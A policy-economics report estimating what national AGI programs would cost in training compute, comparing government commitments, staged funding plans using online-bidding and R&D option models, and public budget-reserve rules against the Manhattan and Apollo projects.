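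A state could get much more compute for a single training run by stopping all other work on developers' chips. The five best-supplied American developers had about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If their supply tripled in 2026 along with the world's, a 100-day run using all of it could do about 5.5e28 FLOP. But about half of OpenAI's compute serves its users, so a government that wanted those chips would have to shut down or ration products that around a billion people use. It would also end the revenue that pays for the companies' next chips, which it would then have to pay for itself.

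The owners would want compensation. Renting those roughly 18 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at $2.74 an hour would cost about $120 billion, almost exactly a year of spending at the Manhattan Project's share. A takeover therefore saves less money than it seems to. Its main advantage is speed, since the chips are already installed and have power. A priority rating like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed is a milder version of a takeover, because it puts the government's orders first without increasing the total supply.

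### What governments have committed

The US government's main national AI program, the Genesis Mission, applies AI to scientific research and doesn't aim at AGI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments of cash, datasets and research facilities from more than 15 agencies. If all $5 billion went into one training run, it would buy 3.1e27 FLOP, about a fiftieth of what one year of Apollo's share would buy.

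Only a small part of the $5 billion goes to the 278 research projects announced on the same day in July 2026. The American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) puts the Energy Department's money for these awards at just over $250 million, enough for 1.6e26 FLOP. The Defense Department expects to commit more than $1.5 billion over two years. Selection for an award doesn't commit the Energy Department to provide funding, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

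Some of the money is probably not new, either. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation, while total federal research funding is due to fall. The think tank IFP found that most of the Energy Department's earlier Genesis awards came from the department's regular annual budget.

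In Europe, the Commission opened a tender on July 30, 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings notes that the original plan, in February 2025, was for €20 billion of funding. The tender is for building data centers, which cost about $5 billion for every 1e27 FLOP they can do in their first 100 days. With the full €30 billion ($35 billion), the data centers together could do a training run of about 7e27 FLOP in that time. Each of seven equal sites could do about 1e27, slightly less than the largest models of 2026 took. If the money were spent on compute at the standard rate instead, the new public share (about $12 billion) would buy 7.3e27 FLOP, and the full €30 billion would buy 2.2e28.

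For other programs, the headline sum is a poor guide to compute. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects by the Center for a New American Security, lists Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud at $3.54 billion. At the standard rate, that would buy 2.2e27 FLOP. But the index lists the project's hardware as somewhat more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which can do about 3e25 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation, roughly a seventieth as much. The money evidently pays for much more than training capacity, which is to be expected because the system is meant to run government services.

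Japan's Noetra, a publicly backed company developing models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. If each chip is as fast as the older B200, the cluster could do about 2e26 FLOP in 100 days. If the chips are twice as fast, it could match the compute used to train Grok 3, a model from early 2025. South Korea has already trained a model, A.X K1, under its national program. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That took about 2e24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

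The programs above are among the more ambitious. CNAS finds that ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed spending, and that national totals elsewhere rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. At the standard rate, $300 million buys about 2e26 FLOP. Most governments therefore spend at least an order of magnitude less than they would need for even 1e27 FLOP once experiments are included.

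Nearly all of these states also need American permission to buy advanced chips. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and Brookings thinks Washington might respond to an independent coalition by attaching license conditions to advanced chips. A coalition with the $160 billion for a 1e29 run could therefore still be unable to buy the chips.

### Who could buy which run before 2030

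The cost estimates at the top of the range assume 2026 prices and could change over the next three years. Suppose that a US program trains in the 8-bit format, that computation per dollar grows 1.3 times each year until the end of 2029, and that the program spends only as much on experiments as on the final run. A 1e30 FLOP run then costs $364 billion instead of $1.6 trillion, and the whole program costs $728 billion, or three years of spending at Apollo's share. A nine-month run would need around 25 gigawatts and about 62 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as the whole world will have at the end of 2026. This is physically possible, but the estimate leaves out the effect of the program's demand on prices, and a 24% price increase would put the program over budget.

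1e31 FLOP remains out of reach under the same assumptions. It would need about 620 million H100-equivalents and 250 gigawatts, more than half of average US electricity generation in 2023.

A government facing a requirement that high should wait or spend its money on something else. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a requirement of 1e30 FLOP with 2026 methods falls to about 1.1e29 by the end of 2028. The US could afford that at Apollo's share if the whole program cost no more than about four times the final run. The fall depends on others continuing the research, so a government could also fund experiments with new methods, which need far fewer chips. Brookings recommends that middle powers adapt existing open-weight models wherever that is cheap and secure, and concentrate on industrial uses.

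The last table shows who could afford each run, measured in physical FLOP. It includes three years of spending and the research multiplier. The coalition has an economy about the size of the EU's, and its entries assume that the US lets it buy the chips.

| Final run | Mid-sized state | Coalition | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 FLOP | Yes, with one or two years at the Manhattan share | Easily | Easily |
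| 1e28 | No, unless it can copy known methods and skip most experiments | Yes, with one or two years at the Manhattan share | Yes, with about a year at the Manhattan share |
| 1e29 | No | Only at the Apollo share, with few experiments and failures | Only at the Apollo share, and only if the whole program costs less than about 4.6 times the final run |
| 1e30 | No | No | Not at 2026 prices; just possible by the end of 2029 if everything goes well |
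| 1e31 | No | No | No |

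## Funding a program in stages when the requirement is unknown

A government that doesn't know whether AGI takes 1e27 or 1e30 FLOP can pay for a small run first, then use the result to decide whether to pay for a bigger one. It avoids paying for the expensive runs if AGI turns out to be cheap, and if AGI turns out to be out of reach, it learns this before spending most of the money. But working in stages takes time, which matters a great deal if somebody else is racing toward the same goal.

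### A program with four stages

Suppose a program plans final runs of 1e27, 1e28, 1e29 and 1e30 FLOP, priced at the standard rate. The planners think each of the four is equally likely to be the smallest that produces AGI, and they will stop at the first success. To get the average cost, multiply each run's price by the chance that the program gets that far:

$1.6 billion + 3/4 × $16 billion + 1/2 × $160 billion + 1/4 × $1.6 trillion ≈ $494 billion

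| Plan | Chance of reaching AGI | Average cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to 1e30 | 100% | $1.6 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Up to four stages | 100% | $494 billion | $1.78 trillion |
| Up to three stages | 75% | $94 billion | $178 billion |
| Up to two stages | 50% | $14 billion | $18 billion |
| One stage | 25% | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

Staging cuts the average cost by more than two-thirds. In the worst case, it costs 11% more than going straight to the 1e30 run. That figure overstates the extra cost, because a team that skipped the stages would still do trial runs at a tenth and a hundredth of that size first.

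The last stage accounts for most of the average cost. A program that stops after the third run, even if that run fails, gives up a quarter of its chance of success and saves $400 billion on average. These sums cover only final runs. If all research compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final run in the first two stages, and 2 to 10 times as much in the third, the three-stage plan costs $214 billion to $936 billion on average.

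The equal odds are a simplifying assumption, and the next table uses other odds. In the fourth row, the planners treat the 1e27 run as practice, because companies had already done runs of about that size by 2026 without reaching AGI.

| Odds for 1e27, 1e28, 1e29 and 1e30 | Average cost, up to four stages | Average cost, up to three | Chance of success within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | $494 billion | $94 billion | 75% |
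| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | $219 billion | $59 billion | 90% |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | $768 billion | $128 billion | 60% |
| 0%, 33%, 33%, 33% | $658 billion | $124 billion | 67% |
| 20% each, and 20% that no run is enough | $750 billion | $110 billion | 60% |

The average four-stage budget varies by a factor of 3.5 depending on the odds assumed, and the average three-stage budget varies by a factor of 2.2. Two advisers who disagree about the odds will therefore disagree less about the three-stage budget, though they may still disagree about whether it will work.

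A stage is worth funding if its chance of success times the value of AGI to the government is greater than its cost. If each of the four stages is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, AGI has to be worth at least $6.4 billion to justify the first stage, $48 billion for the second, $320 billion for the third and $1.6 trillion for the fourth. If there is also a 20% chance that no run is enough, the fourth stage has only a 50% chance of working, and AGI has to be worth at least $3.2 trillion to justify it.

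The value of AGI may also depend on how much compute it turns out to take. A rival may have AGI by the time a program reaches its later stages, which would make it worth less to own. But if AGI costs $1.6 billion, dozens of countries will soon have it, while a system that costs $1.6 trillion would be very hard to copy. The table shows the average benefit minus the average cost, in billions of dollars, for three sets of made-up values and equal odds.

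| Value of AGI if it takes 1e27, 1e28, 1e29 or 1e30 | Stop after 1e27 | Stop after 1e28 | Stop after 1e29 | Stop after 1e30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in every case | 248 | 486 | **656** | 506 |
| 1,000, 800, 600, 400 | 248 | 436 | **506** | 206 |
| 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 | 23 | 86 | 256 | **606** |

In the first two rows, the government should plan to stop after the third run. In the last row, it should be ready to fund every stage, because the most expensive kind of AGI is also the most valuable. A finance ministry and a defense ministry could agree on every cost and probability here and still disagree about whether to fund the fourth stage.

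### How large each step should be

The example makes tenfold steps look better than they are, because it assumes the requirement exactly matches one of the planned runs. Suppose AGI takes slightly more than 1e28 FLOP. The 1e28 run falls just short, and the program has to buy the 1e29 run. It spends $178 billion in total, when a single run of the right size would have cost a little over $16 billion.

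The general rule takes a few lines to derive. Let each run cost r times as much as the one before, and suppose that a run costing x falls just short. The next run costs rx and succeeds. Counting back from it, the runs cost rx, x, x/r, x/r² and so on, which add up to at most rx × r/(r − 1). Since the cheapest sufficient run would have cost barely more than x:

worst-case total spending ÷ minimum = r² ÷ (r − 1)

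This comes to 4 for doubling and about 11 for tenfold steps. Doubling is the best choice by this measure, because with smaller steps the program pays for too many failures, and with larger ones it overshoots by too much.

Computer scientists call this problem online bidding. A bidder who doesn't know a threshold submits rising bids until one reaches it, and pays for all of them. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (2026) gives the example of a scheduler that allows a computing job more and more time until it finishes. Chrobak, Kenyon and colleagues show in *Oblivious Medians via Online Bidding* that no fixed sequence of bids can guarantee a total below 4 times the threshold. A bidder who picks the starting point at random can bring the average total down to e (about 2.72) times the threshold.

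The average for steps of size r is r ÷ ln r. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2026) proves that for r between 2 and e, no plan with the same worst case can have a better average. The paper's bidder randomizes because an opponent picks the threshold. A government has no such opponent, and gets the same average without randomizing if the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere between two steps on a logarithmic scale.

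Taking small steps is slower, though. The next table is based on an assumed nine months per stage, with 100 days for the run and the rest for evaluating it, deciding on the next stage and preparing the next cluster.

| Growth per stage | Worst case, times the minimum | Average, times the minimum | Stages from 1e27 to 1e30 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4.0 | 2.9 | 11 | 8.3 years |
| 3.2x | 4.6 | 2.7 | 7 | 5.3 years |
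| 10x | 11.1 | 4.3 | 4 | 3 years |

Steps of about 3.2x, or half an order of magnitude, look like the best compromise. Compared with doubling, they are slightly cheaper on average, slightly worse in the worst case, and save three years. With a step every nine months, they raise training compute 4.6-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth of the leading companies. Doubling at the same interval raises it only 2.5-fold a year, so the program falls steadily behind.

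Better algorithms reduce the number of stages needed. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run nine months later gets 2.3 times as much out of each operation, so a 3.2x increase in physical compute is a 7.2x increase in effective compute. The program then covers the thousandfold range in five stages instead of seven. The last run takes 1e29 physical FLOP and costs $160 billion, and all five together cost about $230 billion. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's 90% range, the program needs a sixth run, which costs about $500 billion. Either way, the final run costs far less than the $1.6 trillion that a single 1e30 FLOP run would cost today.

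The bidding rule also uses little of the information from a training run. A bidder learns only whether the bid was high enough, while a program gets hundreds of test scores. The program can take a bigger step when the scores are far below the target and a smaller one when they are close. The rule is most useful for planning the sequence before any scores are available.

### When uncertainty is a reason to start

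Economists who study research funding have found that uncertainty can be a reason to start funding a program, provided that the funder can stop later, although officials often treat it as a reason to wait.

The classic model is by Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. The funder pays for each stage as it comes, receives the benefit only after the last one, and can quit at any point. Let C be the expected cost of finishing the project, μ the current best estimate of the final benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate. Under their assumptions, the funder should continue if:

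C ≤ the average of Y over all values of Y above μ

Y is a random quantity that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. (If that seems hard to picture, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, concede that there is "no simple or heuristic story" for the formula.)

Suppose finishing a project will cost $100 billion. If the benefit is certain, it must be at least $100 billion to justify going ahead. If σ is $50 billion, an expected benefit of $79 billion is enough. If σ is $125 billion, the funder should go ahead even when the expected benefit is zero. A wider spread makes very good outcomes more likely, and the funder can avoid most of the cost of very bad ones by quitting if the prospects worsen.

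Roberts and Weitzman assume that each piece of news changes the estimate only a little, and they exclude sudden breakthroughs. A run that crosses the threshold for AGI would be such a breakthrough, so a ministry shouldn't rely on the formula's result for its own program. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the bell curve, however, because it comes from being able to quit.

They also advise funders who can choose the order of the stages to start with those that give the most information per dollar, as aircraft designers test small models in a wind tunnel before building a full-size aircraft. Doing the runs in order of increasing size fits this advice well. In the four-stage example, the first three runs account for 10% of the total cost but settle three-quarters of the cases.

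Some projects have to complete every stage before they produce a return, while others can skip stages, as an oil company can drill without a seismic survey. An AGI program is somewhere in between. The government could try to skip from 1e27 to 1e30, but its engineers would have to solve the problems of the intermediate sizes all at once. Intermediate stages are therefore worth including because they give the staff experience as well as information about the requirement.

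Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the model to a US government plan to make liquid fuel from coal. In 1981 they complained of an "all-or-nothing 'Manhattan Project mentality'" about coal, more than 40 years before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Estimates of the fuel's cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. They argued that Congress should ask whether one more round of investigation was worth its price, rather than whether to build a huge industry. In their main case, a development program with $10 billion in total subsidies was worth starting even if the best estimate put the fuel at up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. They also suspected that three or four chances to stop would be almost as good as continuous review, which is encouraging for a program with only four or five stages.

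### When uncertainty is a reason to wait

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much work the project will take, and only doing the work resolves it. Input cost uncertainty is about outside prices and regulations, which change whether or not the project goes ahead.

In the first example, a project needs $1 now. There is then a 50% chance that it is finished and a 50% chance that it needs another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. The average cost of finishing is $3, so an investor who commits to finishing loses $0.20 on average. But an investor who spends the $1 and stops if the project needs another $4 has an average gain of 0.5 × $2.80 − $1 = $0.40. The investor would learn nothing by waiting, because only spending the first dollar reveals whether the other $4 is needed.

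In the second example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal odds. Building now gains $0.20. An investor who waits learns next year's cost without spending anything and, by building only if it has fallen, gains 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.60 on average.

Real projects have both kinds of uncertainty, and the second can easily outweigh the first. Pindyck looked at American nuclear plants at the end of 1982, when a completed plant was worth about $2,000 per kilowatt and the average expected cost was $1,435. With no uncertainty, construction made sense at an expected cost of up to $1,550. Technical uncertainty alone raised that limit to between $1,609 and $1,881. But regulations were changing unpredictably after the Three Mile Island accident, and a high estimate of that uncertainty lowered the limit to below $900. Utilities that abandoned half-built plants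 may have been right.

Uncertainty about the compute requirement is mostly technical. Further study can narrow the range, but only a large run shows whether a given amount of compute is enough. For any single government the uncertainty is also partly external, because somebody else might do the run and the government could learn from the result. Uncertainty about the price of chips, the supply of export licenses and the speed of algorithmic progress is largely external. Each stage of a program therefore involves a reason to start and a reason to wait, and the case for waiting gets stronger as the runs get bigger. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, waiting a year saves about $1 billion on a $1.6 billion run and $107 billion on a $160 billion run. A government that wants AGI should start the small runs promptly and wait longer before starting the large ones, unless it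 has a rival to worry about.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, seems at first to contradict the idea that uncertainty favors starting. Its optional uncertainty setting gives an imaginary planner several possible curves relating training compute to the share of tasks AI can do. The curves start out identical, but one rises to 100% while the others level off sooner. Suppose five curves end at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of tasks, and the planner gives each a 20% chance. Once AI does more than 40% of tasks, the planner rules out the first two, gives each of the others a one-third chance, and chooses a new investment plan.

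Epoch AI expects this kind of uncertainty to lower or delay investment because the planner is averse to risk and no longer knows that the investment will lead to full automation. The second reason explains the apparent contradiction with Roberts and Weitzman, who widen the range of possible benefits while keeping the average the same. The *GATE* setting adds disappointing outcomes where success had been certain, which lowers the average.

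In the simulation, the true curve is always the one that reaches 100%, so the planner receives only good news. The simulation can therefore show how investment increases as doubts disappear, but not how a government funding a staged program should respond to a failed run.

### The case against half measures

Funding a program in stages assumes that a small program is worth something. Leicht, who priced a coalition of middle powers at $500 billion, thinks it isn't. He argues that a coalition that misses the frontier ends up with a "subsidy-chasing fast-follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders. The follower's model can't replace the best US models if the US keeps them to itself, and if the US sells them freely, the coalition could have bought them instead of building its own. A fast follower can still be useful for private data or for bargaining over prices, but a government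 wouldn't raise hundreds of billions of dollars for those uses.

He also expects the gap to widen by itself. The leading companies use their own best models to do research, and by June 2026 Anthropic had limited the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones. A program that spends its first two years on small runs works with weaker tools than its rivals, so it may be further behind when it reaches the big runs than when it started.

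Review points also create a political problem. Leicht wants the coalition's members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irrevocably, because the US has strong reasons to offer one of them a better deal. Each review gives members a chance to accept such an offer. Reviews also make it harder to recruit researchers from companies, since few people will give up valuable shares to join a project that might close in nine months.

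Juijn and colleagues give an economic version of the argument for their European laboratory. In a "winner-takes-most market", hardly anyone uses the second-best model, so a program with a third of the money may produce much less than a third of the value. They conclude that a large investment is the conservative choice.

Lead times can also make staging slow. If a program orders power only after each result, and each new gas plant takes two years, three reviews could add six years. The leading companies' largest training runs would grow 25-fold during one two-year wait at their recent pace.

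This argument is very strong for a program meant to keep up with American companies. Such a program isn't trying to find the compute threshold for AGI, so it learns little from a run that is deliberately smaller than its rivals' runs. The argument is weaker for a program meant to build AGI, because nobody knows how much money would be enough. If the requirement is 1e30 FLOP, even the $500 billion coalition is a half measure, and its members will have committed all the money before they find out.

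Leicht's own plan also has a natural first stage. He sets aside $25 billion, 5% of the total budget, to rent chips and take over public supercomputers until the new data centers open. At the standard rate, that would pay for a run of 1.6e28 FLOP, more than ten times the size of the largest runs of 2026, but he expects to pay well above that rate, so the real run would be smaller. The coalition could hold its first review at the end of this stage. But he expects the first model to be rudimentary and a few months behind the leaders, so if the coalition required a frontier model at that point, it would close a program that was on schedule.

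### Staging without losing years

A government can avoid much of the delay by ordering the slowest items early, which is affordable because they aren't the most expensive ones. A 100-day run of 1e29 FLOP would need about 23 gigawatts at the efficiency that Berg and Ho assume for their national project. Gas plants with that capacity would cost about $24 billion, or 15% of the price of the run. The government could order them before it knows the result of the 1e28 run. If that run produces AGI, the program will need the electricity to run the AGI.

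The government could also fund the buildings first and delay the rest. In the European laboratory's budget, buildings and their cooling and power equipment make up about a quarter of the capital costs, and the rest goes to chips and the connections between them. Chip orders are harder to delay, because manufacturers want firm orders years ahead for quantities this large. The best compromise may be to reserve a place in the queue and pay a fee for the right to cancel.

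If the program stops, it can rent out what it has built. Juijn and colleagues count on this, and Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month for a data center that xAI built show how much a surplus cluster can earn. But a government may not be able to rely on that income, because if its own 1e29 run disappoints, the companies' runs probably will too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies could sharply cut their spending on bigger models if those models don't bring in revenue. The government would then be trying to rent out millions of chips at the same time as everyone else, and the price would be much lower.

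Learning from companies' training runs also has limits. The safety report put the compute for a leading run at about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies are therefore already paying for the first stage of the example and may soon pay for much of the second. Leaving both stages to them would save a government only $17.6 billion. It would save far more if a company also paid for the third stage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers a run of 2e29 FLOP technically feasible by 2030, but notes that this isn't evidence that any developer will be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

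Waiting for other developers' training runs also requires the government to be able to see the results, and companies don't release all their models. It is a reasonable plan only for a government that doesn't mind being second. A government that wants to prevent a rival from building AGI would learn that 1e29 FLOP is enough only once the rival had built it.

### What to decide before each stage

A review can save money only if the program can fail it. Before the chips start running, the government should therefore write down the target result, the evidence it will accept, and what it will do if the program passes or fails.

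The target should describe what the model can do, such as completing most of a set of month-long research projects to the standard of the program's own staff. "AGI leadership" wouldn't work as a target, since planners could make almost any result fit it. They should also record the scores they expect from a run of that size, so that they can tell a faulty training method from a high compute requirement.

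The program's evidence should come from tasks that weren't in the model's training data, scored by judges whose jobs don't depend on the result. The program should also set the weight of each test in advance, because with enough tests, someone will find one that went well.

The table shows what a rule for the 1e28 stage might look like.

| Result of the 1e28 run | Decision |
|---|---|
| Reaches the target | Stop scaling up. Spend the money on testing and using the model. |
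| Matches the predicted scores but misses the target | Recalculate the odds. Fund the 1e29 run only if its chance of success times the value of AGI is greater than its cost. |
| Falls well short of the predicted scores | Find the fault and repeat the run once, at the same size or smaller. If it falls short again, stop. |
| The judges can't agree | Allow three more months of testing, and order no more chips in the meantime. |

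The second row requires the government to state what AGI is worth to it, which most governments would rather not do. But a government that funds the next stage implicitly sets a minimum on that value. Suppose it sets the value at $500 billion before the program begins. With the equal odds of the first example, it should fund the 1e29 run, which costs $160 billion and by that stage has an even chance of working. It should refuse the 1e30 run even if that run is certain to work.

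South Korea has tried something similar on a small scale. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national AI models and planned to drop one every six months, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. Its support had reached about 200 billion won ($136 million) by the end of that year, The Korea Times (2025) reported. At the first review, in January 2026, the government dropped two teams instead of one, then opened a new round to fill the empty place. This departed from the original plan, according to Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review*.

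The second review, in August, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert evaluation and 25 for user evaluation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Motif, which had joined late, narrowly lost despite its strong benchmark results. The reviews could therefore eliminate teams, which many public programs fail to do.

It was less clear what the results meant for the program as a whole. *South Korea advances three teams to final stage of sovereign AI-model project* (Yoo, 2026) reports the government's claim that the new models were narrowing the gap with the world's leading systems. But Money Today (2026) reported on the same day that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because the gap was significant. Both can be true, since a shrinking gap can still be large. But a rule for dropping the weakest team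 can't settle whether to continue with the strongest. To settle that, the ministry would have needed to decide beforehand how small the gap had to be by August 2026.

A much larger program could go wrong in the same way. The most common sign of trouble would be a change of target after a miss. If the 1e28 model was supposed to replace research staff and doesn't, officials may announce that it was always meant to assist them. A new target is reasonable if the run has shown that the old one measured the wrong thing, but the program should publish both targets, record the run as a failure on the original, and apply the new one only to later runs.

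Another sign is that the government has paid for the next stage before the results of the last one are in. Early orders for power plants and buildings can look much like this in a budget, so the program should set a limit in advance on how much of the next stage it may commit before the review. For a 1e29 run, committing $24 billion to electricity leaves the program free to decide later on the $160 billion for computing. If it has also signed for the chips without a right to cancel, it will owe most of that $160 billion even if the 1e28 run shows that it should stop.

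## Writing the uncertainty into a public budget

Even a staged program needs a figure that a legislature can vote on. Governments often budget for projects whose cost they don't know, and several have published rules for doing it. These rules work fairly well for estimating the cost of a single training run, but badly for estimating how large the run has to be.

### How public bodies budget for uncertain costs

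NASA uses a joint confidence level, the probability that a project will finish within its budget and by its planned date. Analysts attach a cost to each task in the schedule, give the uncertain ones a range, and calculate how often the whole project meets both limits. NASA's *NID 7120.148*, an interim directive from December 2024, requires this analysis for projects expected to cost more than $250 million. Before building starts, NASA must normally budget for a 70% confidence level and provide funding for at least 50%. Officials who approve less must explain why in writing. If the development cost later grows by 30% or more, NASA must set a new baseline and Congress must reauthorize the project.

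The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lets each agency choose its confidence level, the probability that its budget will be enough. GAO's *Cost Contingency* starts from an S curve, which plots this probability for each possible budget. The reserve is the difference between the agency's single best estimate and the cost at its chosen confidence level. GAO notes that agencies commonly budget to the mean, and that 70% or 80% confidence may suit a high-risk program.

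Britain adds a percentage to cost estimates, based on past overruns, to correct for planners' optimism. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* includes starting values of 24% for standard buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment, software and leading-edge projects. Planners then lower the percentage as they deal with particular risks. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million project starts with an uplift of £66 million. Its planners spend £10 million to prevent a £30 million risk, so the cost rises to £110 million and the reserve falls to £36 million. The project doesn't usually get the £36 million. According to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government insures itself, so the department uses the figure to decide how much to hold in reserve for all its projects.

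For most projects these reserves are well under 100%. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, recommends adding 40% to a British rail estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. The James Webb Space Telescope, notorious for its overrun, went from an estimate of $5 billion in 2008 to $8.8 billion, according to Aerospace America, so a 76% reserve would have covered the increase.

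### Why a reserve of 30% or 200% is too small

Suppose a government budgets $16 billion for a final run of 1e28 FLOP and adds a reserve it can spend on a larger run. The table shows the chance that the run is large enough under two assumptions. In one, the requirement is equally likely to be 1e27, 1e28, 1e29 or 1e30 FLOP. In the other, it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1e27 and 1e30 FLOP on a logarithmic scale.

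| Reserve | Total for the final run | Compute | Chance with four equal cases | Chance with evenly spread odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16 billion | 1e28 FLOP | 50% | 33% |
| 30% | $21 billion | 1.3e28 | 50% | 37% |
| 66% | $27 billion | 1.7e28 | 50% | 41% |
| 200% | $48 billion | 3e28 | 50% | 49% |
| 900% | $160 billion | 1e29 | 75% | 67% |

With four separate cases, adding a 200% reserve, which triples the budget, does not raise the chance that the budget is sufficient, because the next case costs ten times as much. If the odds are spread evenly across the range of three orders of magnitude, the same reserve raises that chance by 16 percentage points, because it covers about half an order of magnitude.

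Under NASA's 70% rule, the four-case example would need a budget of at least $160 billion, the price of the 1e29 run, because the 1e28 run gives only a 50% chance. Including all research compute raises that to between $320 billion and $1.6 trillion. For the final run alone, NASA's 50% minimum would require only $16 billion, while the 80% that GAO suggests for some high-risk programs would require $1.6 trillion. Going from 50% to 80% confidence therefore multiplies the price by 100, compared with a 12% increase for a British railway.

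Part of that jump comes from using only four cases. If the odds are spread evenly instead, a budget set at 50%, 70% or 80% confidence costs $51 billion, $201 billion or $402 billion. The 80% budget is still about eight times the 50% budget, so an official's choice of confidence level matters far more than it would for a railway.

Some programs can't reach a 70% joint confidence level at any price. If there is a 40% chance that AGI needs something other than compute, no amount of compute gives more than a 60% chance of success. The deadline also sets a limit. A program that does tenfold stages in order, at nine months each, can finish only two in 18 months, so with the four equally likely cases, its joint confidence level can't exceed 50%.

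Budgeting to the mean errs in the other direction. GAO says that the mean usually falls between the 55th and 65th percentiles of cost. If costs follow a bell curve on a log scale, that range fits projects whose 90th-percentile cost is about two to seven times their 10th-percentile cost. If the 10th and 90th percentiles are instead the prices of the 1e27 and 1e30 runs, the mean is at about the 91st percentile, and the ministry would budget $1.9 trillion.

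A central reserve doesn't help much either. Reserves work because a government has many projects and they don't all overrun at once. GAO cites research showing that if an agency funds every project at 80% confidence, the confidence level for the whole portfolio may be above 95%. But an AGI program that needs another $1.4 trillion would exhaust any such reserve.

The official methods are still useful for estimating the cost of a stage whose size is fixed. For a 1e28 run, all research compute costs $64 billion to $160 billion, with a middle estimate of about $100 billion. If the government rents its chips, the remaining uncertainty is about fourfold. If we treat that as the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, a budget of about $133 billion has a 70% chance of being enough, and one of about $158 billion has an 80% chance. These budgets include reserves of 33% and 58% above the middle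 estimate, similar to those for a railway.

The budget should therefore give both the chance that the program can complete a 1e28 FLOP run for $133 billion by a certain date and the chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough for AGI. The first kind of estimate is enough for NASA, because a telescope that is finished and works has mostly achieved its purpose, but a training run can finish on time and within budget without producing AGI.

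### What the historical comparisons can support

Supporters of a national AGI program like to compare it to the Manhattan Project, which went far over its first estimate. *NASA's Joint Confidence Level Paradox* (Butts and Linton, 2009) gives an original figure of $148 million and a final cost of $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. At the end of 1942, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that developing the bomb would cost $400 million. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the official history, puts the total through 1945 at $1.89 billion.

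Only 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. About 80% went to the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. Nobody knew which production method would work best, so the project built several kinds of plant at once.

An AGI program could copy this by funding several teams with different methods. That protects it against choosing a bad method, but not against a high compute requirement. If three teams split a fixed budget equally, each can afford a final run only a third as large. With evenly spread odds, each team's chance of having enough compute falls by 16 percentage points. Splitting the budget makes sense if planners are less sure which method will work than how much compute it will need.

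The atomic bomb's designers could calculate roughly how much material they needed from measurable properties of uranium and plutonium, and then plan the factories to make it. AGI developers have no comparable measurement from which to calculate how much compute AGI needs. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that by 1942 the scientific path to the bomb was clear enough for money to speed up the work. In 1932, even 40% of US GDP would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, because nobody could have divided the problem into engineering tasks. AGI is further along than nuclear physics was in 1932, since developers know how to improve models with more compute.

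Apollo is the usual example of a sensible reserve. According to an account quoted in The Strategist, NASA's estimators put the cost at about $7 billion in 1961, and managers raised this to $10–12 billion. James Webb, the head of NASA, changed the figure to $20 billion within hours of receiving it. According to NASA, a Budget Bureau draft from November 1962 projected $16.4 billion through 1967.

Webb's $20 billion guess was close to what Apollo actually cost. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) puts direct costs at $20.6 billion, or $25.8 billion with facilities, salaries and overhead. Webb's figure was 186% above the estimators' $7 billion, close to the 200% that Britain now uses for leading-edge projects. But Apollo's planners knew the distance to the Moon. They were unsure how much the rockets and spacecraft would cost to build, and a factor of three was enough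 to cover that. The compute needed for AGI is itself unknown. The same 186% increase on the budget for a 1e28 FLOP run would pay for 2.9e28 FLOP, which is too little if AGI takes 1e29.

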